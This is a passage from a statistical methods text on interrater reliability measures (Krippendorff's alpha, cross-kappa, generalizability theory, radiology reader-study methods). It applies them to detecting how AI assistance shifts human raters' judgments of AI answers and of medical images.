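Other critics prefer raw agreement. Zhao, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could measure true reliability (*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, 2022) and reported its results in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024). Across 384 reconstructed coding sessions, raw agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, while alpha accounted for 31%. Alpha was almost as closely related to how evenly raters used the categories (29%), although that evenness was unrelated to true reliability.

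This is a serious result, but it depends on what reliability means. In the experiment, reliability means agreement that doesn't come from random rating. Two raters who sincerely judge nearly everything to be A can be highly reliable in this sense, even though their ratings barely distinguish one item from another. Krippendorff wants to know whether the ratings distinguish the items, and an experiment can't show which kind of reliability a researcher needs.

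In comparisons of AI answers, alpha can depend on how researchers label the options. Suppose two raters compare a new model's answers (A) with an old model's (B) on ten pairs. Both prefer A on eight pairs, and they disagree on two, so alpha is −0.06. If the researchers instead label the answers in each pair 1 and 2 at random, the eight agreed choices might become four 1s and four 2s. Alpha would then be 0.62, although the raters prefer the same answers as before. With the first labels, alpha measures whether raters agree on which pairs the old model won, and with the second, whether they agree on which answer is better.

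Researchers who report alpha should also report raw agreement and how often raters used each category. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures in language research, cites evidence that many dataset papers ignore category imbalance.

### The 0.667 and 0.800 benchmarks

Krippendorff usually advises requiring an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. Artstein and Poesio report that he first offered the lower limit very cautiously, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Landis and Koch, in another popular scale, describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. That range includes values such as 0.65, which are too low even for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's guideline.

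Response error alone can keep alpha below these benchmarks. Suppose all raters prefer the same answer in every pair, each option is the favourite equally often, and each rater independently errs at rate *e*. With many items, alpha is (1 − 2*e*)². It reaches 0.800 only if the error rate is no more than about 5%, and 0.667 only if the rate is no more than about 9%. Raters with the 13% error rate of Clayton and colleagues' conjoint surveys would have an alpha of 0.54 even if they had identical preferences.

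Real raters also have different preferences. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), in which people compared AI answers, reports an alpha of 0.25. This is in the normal range for subjective tasks, and a fixed minimum of 0.667 would rule out such data.

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, suggest working out what a given level of agreement means for the specific task. They created 4,900 simulated evaluators by adding known amounts of systematic and random error to 300 time measurements, then used these to relate agreement to error. A researcher could then choose an agreement threshold based on how much error the study can tolerate.

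Even a high threshold for alpha may not protect a model trained on the ratings. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a few disagreements were harmful if they followed a pattern the model could learn, while much noisier data did little harm if the disagreements had no such pattern. A modest tendency among raters to copy an AI's mistakes could therefore damage a reward model more than frequent accidental clicks.

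### What happens to alpha when preferences change

Alpha can stay the same even after the largest possible preference shift, in which raters reverse every preference. Suppose the two raters with four agreed As and four agreed Bs each read a set of AI critiques and both reverse all their preferences. The agreed As become agreed Bs, the agreed Bs become agreed As, and the two disagreements remain, so alpha is still 0.62. The same happens with scores out of 100 if every rater subtracts each score from 100, so that 30 becomes 70.

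A partial reversal can make alpha misleading by lowering it even though the raters are no less consistent with each other. If both raters switch from A to B on only three of the items where they agreed, they still agree on 80% of items, but alpha falls from 0.62 to 0.41 because B is now more common, with 16 Bs and four As.

If all raters copy an AI's suggestion on every item, Dₒ is zero and alpha rises to 1, as long as the AI suggests A for some items and B for others. If it always suggests A, Dₑ is also zero and alpha is undefined. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement is inflated unless raters work independently, and raters who all see the same suggestion are not working independently. But alpha would also be 1 if the AI had shown all the raters conclusive evidence and each had judged it carefully.

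Smaller rises, like those recorded in some experiments with AI suggestions, are equally ambiguous. If raters share the same preferences, favor each of the two options on half the items, and err 10% of the time, their alpha is 0.64. Alpha rises to 0.81 if assistance halves their error rate. It also rises to 0.81 if they all copy the AI on 47% of the items and err as often as before on the rest, provided the AI's suggestions are also evenly divided between the options.

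One way to investigate this is to treat the AI as another rater. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model's labels to those of human annotators and calculates alpha for the mixed group. Comparing this alpha when raters work with and without AI assistance could show whether their labels had moved closer to the AI's, though not whether the AI had convinced them.

A fall in alpha is no easier to interpret. Suppose ten raters with identical preferences and no response error judge ten items, choosing A on five and B on five. Alpha is 1. An AI critique then persuades five of the raters to value caution over detail, and they reverse all their choices. Every item now has five votes for each option, and alpha drops to −0.10. This is below the value of about 0 expected from random clicking, even though every rater would give the same answers again tomorrow.

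A task may be designed to reveal this kind of disagreement. Participants in *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) used a slider to set their own thresholds for a judgment, and alpha was only 0.06. The paper says this was to be expected, because there was no correct threshold for people to converge on.

If alpha differs between assisted and unassisted raters by more than sampling error, either their agreement on individual items or the overall spread of their ratings has changed. Raw agreement and the category counts can help determine which. But researchers can't tell from these figures why raters agree more or less, and an unchanged alpha doesn't show that preferences stayed the same. To detect a complete reversal of preferences, researchers have to compare ratings across the two conditions, either between groups or within each rater.

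### Alpha within one rater

Researchers can calculate alpha for a single rater by treating two rounds of ratings as if they came from two people. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses alpha to study how consistently AI judges repeat their own ratings. Krippendorff considers agreement with oneself weaker evidence than agreement between raters, because people can repeat their own idiosyncrasies. But comparing raters with themselves is useful for detecting a changed preference, because unusual tastes are measured only against the same rater's earlier ratings.

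If a rater picks A on five items and B on five without help, then reverses every choice after seeing AI critiques, the rater's alpha between the two rounds is −0.90. Alpha between raters wouldn't show this reversal if everyone made it. In the example with two camps, the five raters who changed sides would each have an alpha of −0.90 between rounds, and the other five would each have an alpha of 1. If all ten then judged the items again and made the same choices, everyone's alpha between the second and third rounds would be 1, which would confirm that the disagreement wasn't noise.

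Analysts should calculate alpha separately for each rater who has enough repeated items. If one rater always answers A and another always answers B, pooling their repeats gives an alpha of 1, because their different habits increase Dₑ. Each rater's separate alpha is undefined, because a rater who always gives the same answer provides no evidence of being able to tell items apart.

Response error, drift and memory affect this version of alpha just as they affect the flip rate. When a rater uses two options equally often, alpha over many items is approximately 1 − 2 × flip rate. If every rater in the invented experiment used the options equally often, the unassisted group's 18% flip rate would correspond to an alpha of 0.64 and the assisted group's 26% to an alpha of 0.48. Distraction, copying and sincere changes of mind could each still explain the difference between the groups.

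## Comparing agreement between assisted and unassisted groups

Comparing ratings between assisted and unassisted groups can reveal a reversal of preferences that measuring agreement within each group would miss. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) extends Cohen's kappa to compare any two groups that rate the same items under different conditions.

### Cross-kappa

Cross-kappa pairs each rating from one group with ratings from the other, and never compares two raters in the same group:

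cross-kappa = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, one from each group. Dₑ is the average difference when the two ratings, still one from each group, can come from any items. With *n* items, *R* ratings per item in one group and *S* in the other, Dₒ is an average over *nRS* pairs and Dₑ is an average over *n*²*RS*. As with alpha, the difference is 0 or 1 for categories and the squared gap for scores.

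The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives an example with four items and two groups of two raters, who choose between two labels. Pairing every rating from one group with every rating from the other gives 64 pairs, of which 43.75% differ. In 16 of those pairs, both ratings are of the same item, and 25% of these differ. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.4375, or 0.43.

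Wong and colleagues based cross-kappa on kappa because, unlike alpha, kappa lets the two groups use the categories at different rates. Cross-kappa can be negative if the groups have opposing preferences, although Wong and colleagues write that it lies between 0 and 1 apart from sampling error. For example, the earlier raters who shared the same preferences had an alpha of 0.64 because they erred 10% of the time. If assistance reversed all their preferences, cross-kappa would be −0.64.

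### Correcting for noise

A low cross-kappa can mean that the groups have different preferences or just that their ratings are noisy. Suppose both groups have identical preferences, but unassisted raters err 10% of the time and assisted raters 2%. Two ratings from different groups match if both are right or both are wrong, so they match 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% of the time. Cross-kappa is then 0.77, and all of the disagreement comes from rating error.

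The psychologist Charles Spearman solved a similar problem for correlations in 1904. Suppose each recorded score is a true score plus a random error, so that *x* = *T* + *E* in one group and *y* = *U* + *F* in the other. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they cancel out of the covariance, and cov(*x*, *y*) = cov(*T*, *U*). They don't cancel out of the variances. The variance of *x* is var(*T*) + var(*E*), which equals var(*T*) divided by the reliability of *x*, and the same goes for *y*. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

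recorded correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Dividing the recorded correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities recovers the true correlation. This *correction for attenuation* can be large. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated two psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise, which reduced a true correlation of 0.78 to 0.33.

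Wong and colleagues put cross-kappa in place of the recorded correlation:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

In the example with 10% and 2% error rates, the groups' reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.92, and the normalised value is 1. The substitution works because kappa equals the ordinary correlation when there are two categories and both sides use them at the same rates. In Wong and colleagues' data, normalised cross-kappa and Spearman's corrected correlation were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.99.

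### Facial expressions in three cities

Those data consist of 3.9 million yes-or-no judgments of facial expressions in 38,499 videos. Each rater made 31 of these judgments per video, one for each of 30 emotions and one for "unsure". Up to two raters in each of Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged each video, using the same platform and form.

| Emotion | Cities compared | Reliability within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
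|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Kuala Lumpur, Budapest | 0.75, 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.02, 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.15 |

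The most striking case is contentment. Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well with others in their own city but no better than chance with raters in the other city, a difference that reliability alone did not reveal. For awe, the cross-kappa is almost as low, at 0.08, but raters within each city hardly agreed either. After the correction, the two cities' judgments of awe look moderately similar.

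The value for shame is impossible for a true correlation. Mexico City's reliability was only 0.02, and dividing by the square root of such a small number magnifies any sampling error.

We can't tell from the dataset why the cities differed, since their raters may have differed in culture, language and training. Randomly assigning raters to AI assistance avoids this problem, because assistance is then the only systematic difference between the groups.

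### An invented comparison

Suppose reliability is 0.40 among unassisted raters and 0.70 among assisted raters, and cross-kappa is 0.42. The reliability of 0.40 is within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that Wong and colleagues give as typical when people judge their satisfaction or preferences in product tests.

The assisted and unassisted groups rank the items differently, even after correcting for noise. Unassisted raters agree slightly more with assisted raters (0.42) than with each other (0.40), but the increase is smaller than the lower noise in the assisted ratings would produce on its own. Assisted raters agree with each other at 0.70, so if the groups differed only in noise, cross-kappa would be √(0.40 × 0.70), or 0.53. The normalised value is therefore 0.42 ÷ 0.53, or 0.79, rather than the 1 expected from a difference in noise alone.

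If everyone within each group had the same favourite in each pair of answers, and each option were the favourite equally often, a value of 0.79 would mean that the two groups had opposite favourites on about one pair in ten.

Agreement within each group doesn't show which group's judgments are better. To find that out, researchers need a third group whose judgments they trust. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a test, with experts as the third group, of new tools for people who check whether advertisements break Google's policies. People using the old tools agreed with each other more than the experts did, but they flagged too many advertisements. The new tools lowered agreement considerably, which would have looked like a failure if reliability were the only measure, but the combined verdicts of the people using them were much closer to the experts'.

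### Random halves as a baseline

A normalised value of 0.79 could still be due to chance. When Rouder and colleagues ran simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, Spearman's correction gave values from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1.

To estimate how much normalised cross-kappa varies by chance, researchers randomly split the unassisted raters into two halves and calculate it between them, as if one half had been assisted. Both halves worked under the same conditions, so the result should be close to 1. Researchers repeat this with 1,000 random splits. If the middle 95% of the values run from 0.90 to 1.12, the chance assignment of raters to groups is an unlikely explanation for a value of 0.79. But 0.79 would be within the expected range if those values ran from 0.70 to 1.40.

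Researchers have to split the unassisted group by rater. If they split it by rating, the same person could appear in both halves, and that person's unusual tastes would make the halves look too similar. Half a group also gives less stable results than a whole one. Researchers can solve this by recruiting twice as many unassisted raters, so that each half is as large as the assisted group. If assistance reduces noise, the range from the unassisted halves will probably still be a little too wide, which makes the test conservative.

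A related method shuffles the group labels. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) studied safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 people from different demographic groups. They kept each person's ratings together, randomly reassigned the demographic profiles many times, and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a more extreme result than the real ones. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, but these ratings are not independent because they share raters and items.

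Shuffling the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" would test whether assistance had any effect, including on noise, so it wouldn't isolate a difference in preferences. The measure that Prabhakaran and colleagues use has a similar drawback, because it divides a group's own reliability by its cross-kappa with everyone else. White men's score of 1.26 (0.218 ÷ 0.173) suggests a distinct shared perspective, but the more careful group would score 1.20 in the example where both groups had identical preferences and error rates of 10% and 2%. Normalised cross-kappa avoids this problem by using both groups' reliabilities.

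### Mistakes that come from a shared suggestion

Spearman's correction assumes independent errors, but raters who see the same AI suggestion may all make the same mistake. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) describes the equivalent problem in laboratories, where one slip in preparing a sample can affect everything measured in it. Such errors don't cancel out, and they create correlations of their own.

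Suppose again that all raters have the same preferences and that unassisted raters err 10% of the time. Assisted raters copy the AI on every pair, and the AI recommends the answer the raters like less on 10% of pairs. The assisted group's reliability is 1, because its raters all make the same mistakes. Cross-kappa is 0.64, and the normalised value is 0.64 ÷ √(0.64 × 1), or 0.80. This is almost the same as in the invented comparison, even though nobody's preference has changed here.

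Some psychometricians would say that the reliability of 1 is correct. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, argue that in classical test theory, reliability describes a particular test, group and procedure together, and that any influence that would recur under the same conditions is part of the true score. They apply this even to a loud noise that disrupts part of an exam. By this definition, the AI's influence is part of the assisted group's true scores, and 0.80 correctly describes how similar the two procedures' results are, but not how similar the raters' preferences are. Shared suggestions cause the same problem for models that estimate individual raters' errors.

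### Changes in the totals

Assistance could also make raters more generous. If every score rises by the same amount, neither the ranking of the items nor an ordinary correlation changes. Cross-kappa falls because it squares the gaps between scores, but only slightly. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 20 and assistance adds five points to each one, the normalised value falls from 1 to 0.97. Researchers therefore need to compare average scores, or the totals in each category, separately.

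For two categories, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which requires paired data. The pairs could be the two groups' majority verdicts on each item. Suppose the groups judge 200 answers and agree that 60 are harmful and 100 are harmless. Of the other 40, only the assisted group calls 30 harmful, and only the unassisted group calls ten harmful. As Penn State's *Advanced Topics I* explains, the 160 agreed verdicts carry no information about which group finds more answers harmful. If assistance had no effect on the totals, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

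(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

A value this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. But if the disagreements had split 20–20, the statistic would have been zero, even though the groups disagreed on a fifth of the answers. McNemar's test can miss a change in ranking, and a correlation can miss a change in the totals, so researchers need both.

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to three or more categories. Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, apply it to the eyesight of 7,477 women, graded at four levels. The right eye was in the top grade for 26.4% of the women and the left eye for 25.5%. The grade distributions of the two eyes differed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.008), although the differences were small. Sun and Yang note that for ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, tests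 that use the order can be much more powerful.

Both tests assume independent pairs. Majority verdicts break this assumption because the same raters contribute to many of them. In a small group, two unusually severe raters could change the verdict on dozens of items. Shuffling raters between the groups while keeping each rater's ratings together, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do, gives a safer test of the totals.

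### Changes that cancel out

Even if the rankings and totals match, individual raters may have changed their minds. Suppose that, of every ten raters, seven prefer detailed answers and three prefer cautious ones. AI critiques then persuade three of the seven to prefer cautious answers and all three of the others to prefer detailed ones. Six in ten raters have changed their preference, but the assisted group still splits seven to three, and normalised cross-kappa is still about 1. If the two groups contain different people, researchers have no earlier ratings from the assisted raters that would reveal the change.

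## Generalizability theory: dividing variation among its sources

To find changes of mind that cancel out in the totals, researchers need the same people to judge the same items more than once. Repeated ratings vary because some items are better than others, raters differ in severity and taste, and both can change from day to day. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues presented in a 1972 book, estimates how much each source of variation contributes. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) explains how it splits the single error term of classical test theory into separate sources.

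### A rating as a sum of effects

Suppose several raters score the same AI answers in several sessions. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + rater + occasion + item×rater + item×occasion + rater×occasion + residual

The item effect is how far an item's average, over all possible raters and occasions, lies above or below the overall mean. The rater and occasion effects are defined the same way. An interaction, written with ×, is the part of a score that the separate effects don't predict. If an answer is half a point better than average and a rater is half a point harsher than average, we expect an average score. If this rater always scores the answer a point higher than that, the extra point is an item×rater interaction.

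Each effect has a variance, called a *variance component*. If the effects are unrelated, the components add up to the total variance of a single score. In this invented example, the total is 1:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 | Raters in general think some answers are better than others |
| Rater | 0.05 | Some raters are more severe than others |
| Occasion | 0.01 | Everyone scores higher in some sessions |
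| Item×rater | 0.20 | Raters have lasting personal tastes |
| Item×occasion | 0.02 | Everyone favours certain answers in one session, perhaps because of that day's news |
| Rater×occasion | 0.04 | A rater is harsher than usual on one day |
| Residual | 0.38 | Everything else, including slips |

Both item×rater effects and the residual make raters disagree, but only the item×rater effects recur when a rater judges the same item again, so raters can agree with themselves more than with each other. Across items, one rater's scores in one session have a variance of 0.90. This excludes the rater, occasion and rater×occasion effects, which shift all the items equally. Two raters in the same session share only the item and item×occasion effects, so their scores correlate at 0.32 ÷ 0.90, or 0.36. One rater's scores in two sessions share the item and item×rater effects, so they correlate at 0.50 ÷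 0.90, or 0.56.

The residual includes both response error and any sincere but passing change in one rater's opinion of one item. To separate the two, researchers would need raters to judge the same item more than once in a session.

### Facets, designs and the two kinds of study

Raters and occasions are *facets*, sets of conditions under which researchers could have measured the same items. Two facets are *crossed* if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when all raters attend all sessions. If each rater works on different days, occasions are *nested* within raters. Nesting merges effects, so researchers could no longer tell a day when everyone was harsh from a day when only one rater was. They would find a single variance of 0.05 instead of separate variances of 0.01 and 0.04.

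A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and *fixed* if researchers care only about the conditions they used. Raters are usually random, because developers want to know what other raters would say. But a company with a permanent panel of five raters might treat them as fixed, and then the panel's shared and personal tastes would both count as part of what the company wants to measure.

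A *G study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components. A *D study* (decision study) uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as designs with more raters or fewer sessions. A D study usually needs no new data, because averaging over several conditions divides the relevant variances by the number of conditions.

There are two coefficients, depending on how people will use the scores. The relative coefficient, also called the generalizability coefficient, applies when only the ranking of the items matters:

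relative coefficient = item ÷ (item + item×rater ÷ *R* + item×occasion ÷ *O* + residual ÷ *RO*)

Here *R* is the number of raters, *O* is the number of occasions, and each source's name stands for its variance. The rater, occasion and rater×occasion effects are absent because they raise or lower every item equally. They matter when a score must reach a fixed standard, such as an average of 4 out of 5 before a model is released. The absolute coefficient, also called the dependability coefficient, therefore adds their variances to the denominator, as rater ÷ *R* + occasion ÷ *O* + rater×occasion ÷ *RO*.

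With five raters and one occasion, the relative error is 0.20 ÷ 5 + 0.02 + 0.38 ÷ 5, or 0.136, and the relative coefficient is 0.30 ÷ 0.436, or 0.69. The absolute error also includes the other three effects, which add 0.05 ÷ 5 + 0.01 + 0.04 ÷ 5, or 0.028, so the absolute coefficient is 0.30 ÷ 0.464, or 0.65.

| Design | Ratings per item | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 1 occasion | 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
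| 5 raters, 2 occasions | 10 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 raters, 1 occasion | 10 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

New raters help slightly more than a second session, because they average out personal tastes as well as noise. These figures assume that every rater judges every item. If each item had its own five raters, an item could rank low just because its raters were severe, and the relative coefficient for one occasion would fall from 0.69 to 0.66.

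The best use of a budget depends on the variance components. Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored students on five practical tasks. The students were what researchers wanted to measure, and tasks and raters were the facets. Differences between raters added little variation, probably because the raters were well trained and had clear scoring rules, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Five tasks with three raters gave a relative coefficient of 0.73 from 15 scores per student, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 from ten scores.

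### What a single occasion hides

If researchers hold only one session, the occasion effects merge with other effects. In the invented example, the item variance would appear to be 0.32, because researchers couldn't tell an answer that everyone liked only that day from one that everyone likes consistently. The relative coefficient for five raters would appear to be 0.73, when it is 0.69.

The more serious loss is that the item×rater and residual components merge into one variance of 0.58, so the data don't show how much of the disagreement between raters would recur. Lasting personal tastes could account for anywhere from none to all of it.

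When a facet has only one condition, the error looks too small and the coefficient too large. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. In the science assessment, for example, the variance components imply that two raters' scores for a single task would correlate at 0.84, but a single score on one task has a relative coefficient of only 0.32 as a measure of how well the student does on such tasks generally.

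Adding more raters to a single session doesn't help, and neither does averaging many single-session studies, because each has the same problem. Brennan's remedy is an auxiliary study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two conditions of the missing facet. For ratings of AI answers, a subset of raters could judge a subset of the items again in a second session.

### Adding assistance

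Assistance is a fixed facet with two conditions, with and without. It has a main effect and interactions, and each has a counterpart in the variation between unassisted sessions:

| Effect | What differs when raters have assistance | Unassisted counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | The average score | Occasion and rater×occasion |
| Item×assistance | How raters as a group rank the items | Item×occasion |
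| Rater×assistance | Which raters are severe | Rater×occasion |
| Item×rater×assistance | Individual raters' opinions of particular items | Residual |

A main effect can look convincing even when it is only an occasion effect. Suppose the five raters score 200 items in two unassisted sessions. Given the variance components, the difference between the sessions' averages has a standard deviation of 0.19 points, so a rise of 0.2 points in an assisted session would be unremarkable. Rating more items would barely reduce this variation, because nearly all of it comes from sessions in which everyone, or one rater, is unusually harsh or generous.

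The item×assistance component comes closer to a shared shift in preferences. Suppose the raters complete two unassisted sessions and one assisted session. The item×occasion variance between the two unassisted sessions is 0.02, and the same calculation for an unassisted and an assisted session gives 0.08. The change of occasion accounts for 0.02 of that, and the remaining 0.06 is item×assistance variance.

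The earlier analysis included this 0.06 in the item variance of 0.30 because both of its sessions were unassisted. Only the remaining 0.24 is common to both conditions. If items vary equally in both conditions, their underlying scores with and without assistance correlate at 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. This is analogous to a normalised cross-kappa of 0.80, except that the same people provide both sets of ratings.

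A large rater×assistance variance means that assistance makes some raters harsher and others more generous, without necessarily changing which answers they prefer. Changes of mind that cancel out in the averages appear in the item×rater×assistance variance.

With one rating per rater, item and session, this last effect cannot be separated from the residual. A residual of 0.38 between unassisted sessions and 0.50 between an unassisted and an assisted session could mean that raters changed their minds in different directions, or that assistance made their ratings noisier. A second assisted session would help distinguish these explanations, because noise would also make the assisted sessions disagree with each other.

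Like alpha and cross-kappa, these variances can't show why ratings changed. An experiment with only one AI assistant also can't separate the effect of AI assistance in general from the effect of that assistant, however many raters take part.

### Negative estimates, two-way choices and missing ratings

The classic way to estimate variance components is by subtraction. If each of five raters scores every item once, then, as NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, sets out:

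item variance = (mean square for items − mean square for the residual) ÷ 5

The mean square for items is five times the variance of the items' average scores. Noise makes these averages differ even when all items are equally good, so the formula subtracts the amount due to noise. In the single-session example, the expected mean squares are about 2.18 for items and 0.58 for noise, which gives (2.18 − 0.58) ÷ 5, or 0.32.

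When the true variance is close to zero, chance can make the first mean square smaller than the second, which makes the estimate negative. A variance cannot be negative, so analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. This is sensible for a single estimate but biases estimates upward on average, because it corrects only estimates that are too low. A small positive estimate of the item×assistance variance is therefore weak evidence of an effect, unless it exceeds what the same procedure gives for unassisted sessions.

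Facets with few conditions cause a different problem. With two sessions, the occasion variance is estimated from a single difference. Even if nothing else affected the scores, a 95% confidence interval would run from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. The estimate of the item×occasion variance is much more stable, because each of the 200 items provides a difference.

When ratings are binary, the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose assistance raises the log-odds of a "harmful" label by 1 for every item. An item that 50% of raters call harmful without assistance rises to 73%, but one that starts at 95% rises only to 98%. There is therefore an item×assistance interaction on the probability scale, but only a main effect on the log-odds scale. Researchers should report which scale they used and check whether their conclusion holds on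 the other.

Choices between two options also contain unavoidable chance variation. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, explains that a rater who picks A with probability *p* produces a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for close calls. To distinguish a rater's unusual taste from a chance choice, the rater must judge the same item more than once.

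Most researchers now fit *mixed models*, which jointly estimate fixed effects, such as assistance, and the variances of random effects. These models can handle missing ratings, which are common outside experiments. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, describe British exam marking in which pairs of markers overlap irregularly and the candidates differ from question to question. The design is neither crossed nor nested, so they adapted the standard calculations and analysed each question separately.

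Variances near zero are a problem for mixed models too. A common test compares how well the model fits with and without an interaction. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the usual reference distribution is wrong for this test because a variance can't be negative. For a test statistic of 3.0, the usual distribution gives a *p*-value of 0.083 and the correct one gives half that, 0.042.

### Reader studies in radiology

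Radiology has the most developed methods for measuring how an aid changes human judgment. In a *reader study*, several doctors (the readers) judge the same scans (the cases) with and without an aid, and the researchers know which patients had the disease. Most studies summarise each reader's performance as an *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the reader scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

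An AUC describes a whole set of cases, so it hides the variation between them. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz found a way to recover a value for each case. For each reader and condition, the analyst leaves out one case, recalculates the AUC, and computes a *pseudovalue*:

pseudovalue = *N* × AUC with all *N* cases − (*N* − 1) × AUC without that case

If 100 cases give an AUC of 0.900 and leaving one out raises it to 0.902, that case's pseudovalue is 100 × 0.900 − 99 × 0.902, or 0.702. This is below 0.900 because the case lowered the reader's AUC. The analyst then divides the variation in the pseudovalues among readers, cases and their interactions with the aid. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, does this for 56 cases, treating readers and cases as random and the imaging condition as fixed.

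Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette's method works directly with the AUCs. Because all readers see the same cases, their errors are correlated, and the method estimates these correlations. As Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, sets out, the variance of the average difference between two conditions with *J* readers is:

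(2 ÷ *J*) × [mean square for condition×reader + *J* × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The mean square reflects how much the aid's effect differs from reader to reader. Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and Cov₃ is the covariance between their errors in different conditions. If the aid makes particular cases easier or harder for everyone, readers' errors are more alike within a condition than between conditions, so Cov₂ exceeds Cov₃. Adding readers shrinks the first part of the formula but not the second, because new readers don't add new cases.

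Hillis unified the two methods, and *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* applies the unified form to AI help with stroke scans.

Hillis also simulated studies in which the two conditions were identical, so readers' scores differed only by random error, as in an unassisted repeat. The true difference between Cov₂ and Cov₃ is then zero, and the estimate was negative about half the time. With three readers and 50 cases, about 10% of the simulated studies produced a negative value for the whole variance, which makes a significance test impossible. With ten readers and 100 cases, only 0.3% did. The standard method, which replaces a negative Cov₂ − Cov₃ with zero, never produced a negative variance, and its average false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 5%.

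*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the Obuchowski–Rockette method to test a commercial AI tool. Six radiologists judged 258 scans, half of them malignant, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with the tool's suggested location and malignancy score on screen. The average AUC rose by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.050), from 0.921 to 0.953. Median reading time fell from six seconds to three.

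The interval accounts for the choice of readers and cases but not of occasions. All six radiologists worked unassisted first, so practice, memory and drift could contribute to the apparent effect of the AI. Randomising the order would have spread these influences over both conditions. The study also had no second unassisted session to measure how much performance changes without the AI.

Readers can differ greatly in how much they gain from AI assistance. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers' AUCs rose by between 0.04 and 0.16. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found that five cardiologists' average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883 with AI assistance, which could be chance (*p* = 0.064). When the researchers left out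 the one cardiologist whose accuracy had fallen, the gain grew from 0.018 to 0.028 and became significant (*p* = 0.005). They rightly call this analysis exploratory, since removing the worst result will always improve the average. If readers are a random facet, the excluded cardiologist represents all the others who would respond to the AI in the same way.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Thirteen physicians looked for abnormalities in 750 images, once with AI and once without. AI assistance raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.909 and a measure of agreement between readers from 0.26 to 0.72. Every reader found more of the abnormalities with AI, but the improvement ranged from 18 to 66 percentage points.

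Some of the extra agreement was agreement with the AI's mistakes. Readers followed the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. The 70% figure does not measure deference, because unassisted readers overlooked 46% of all abnormalities and might have overlooked many of the same ones. A fairer comparison would use unassisted readers' results on the images where the AI missed an abnormality.

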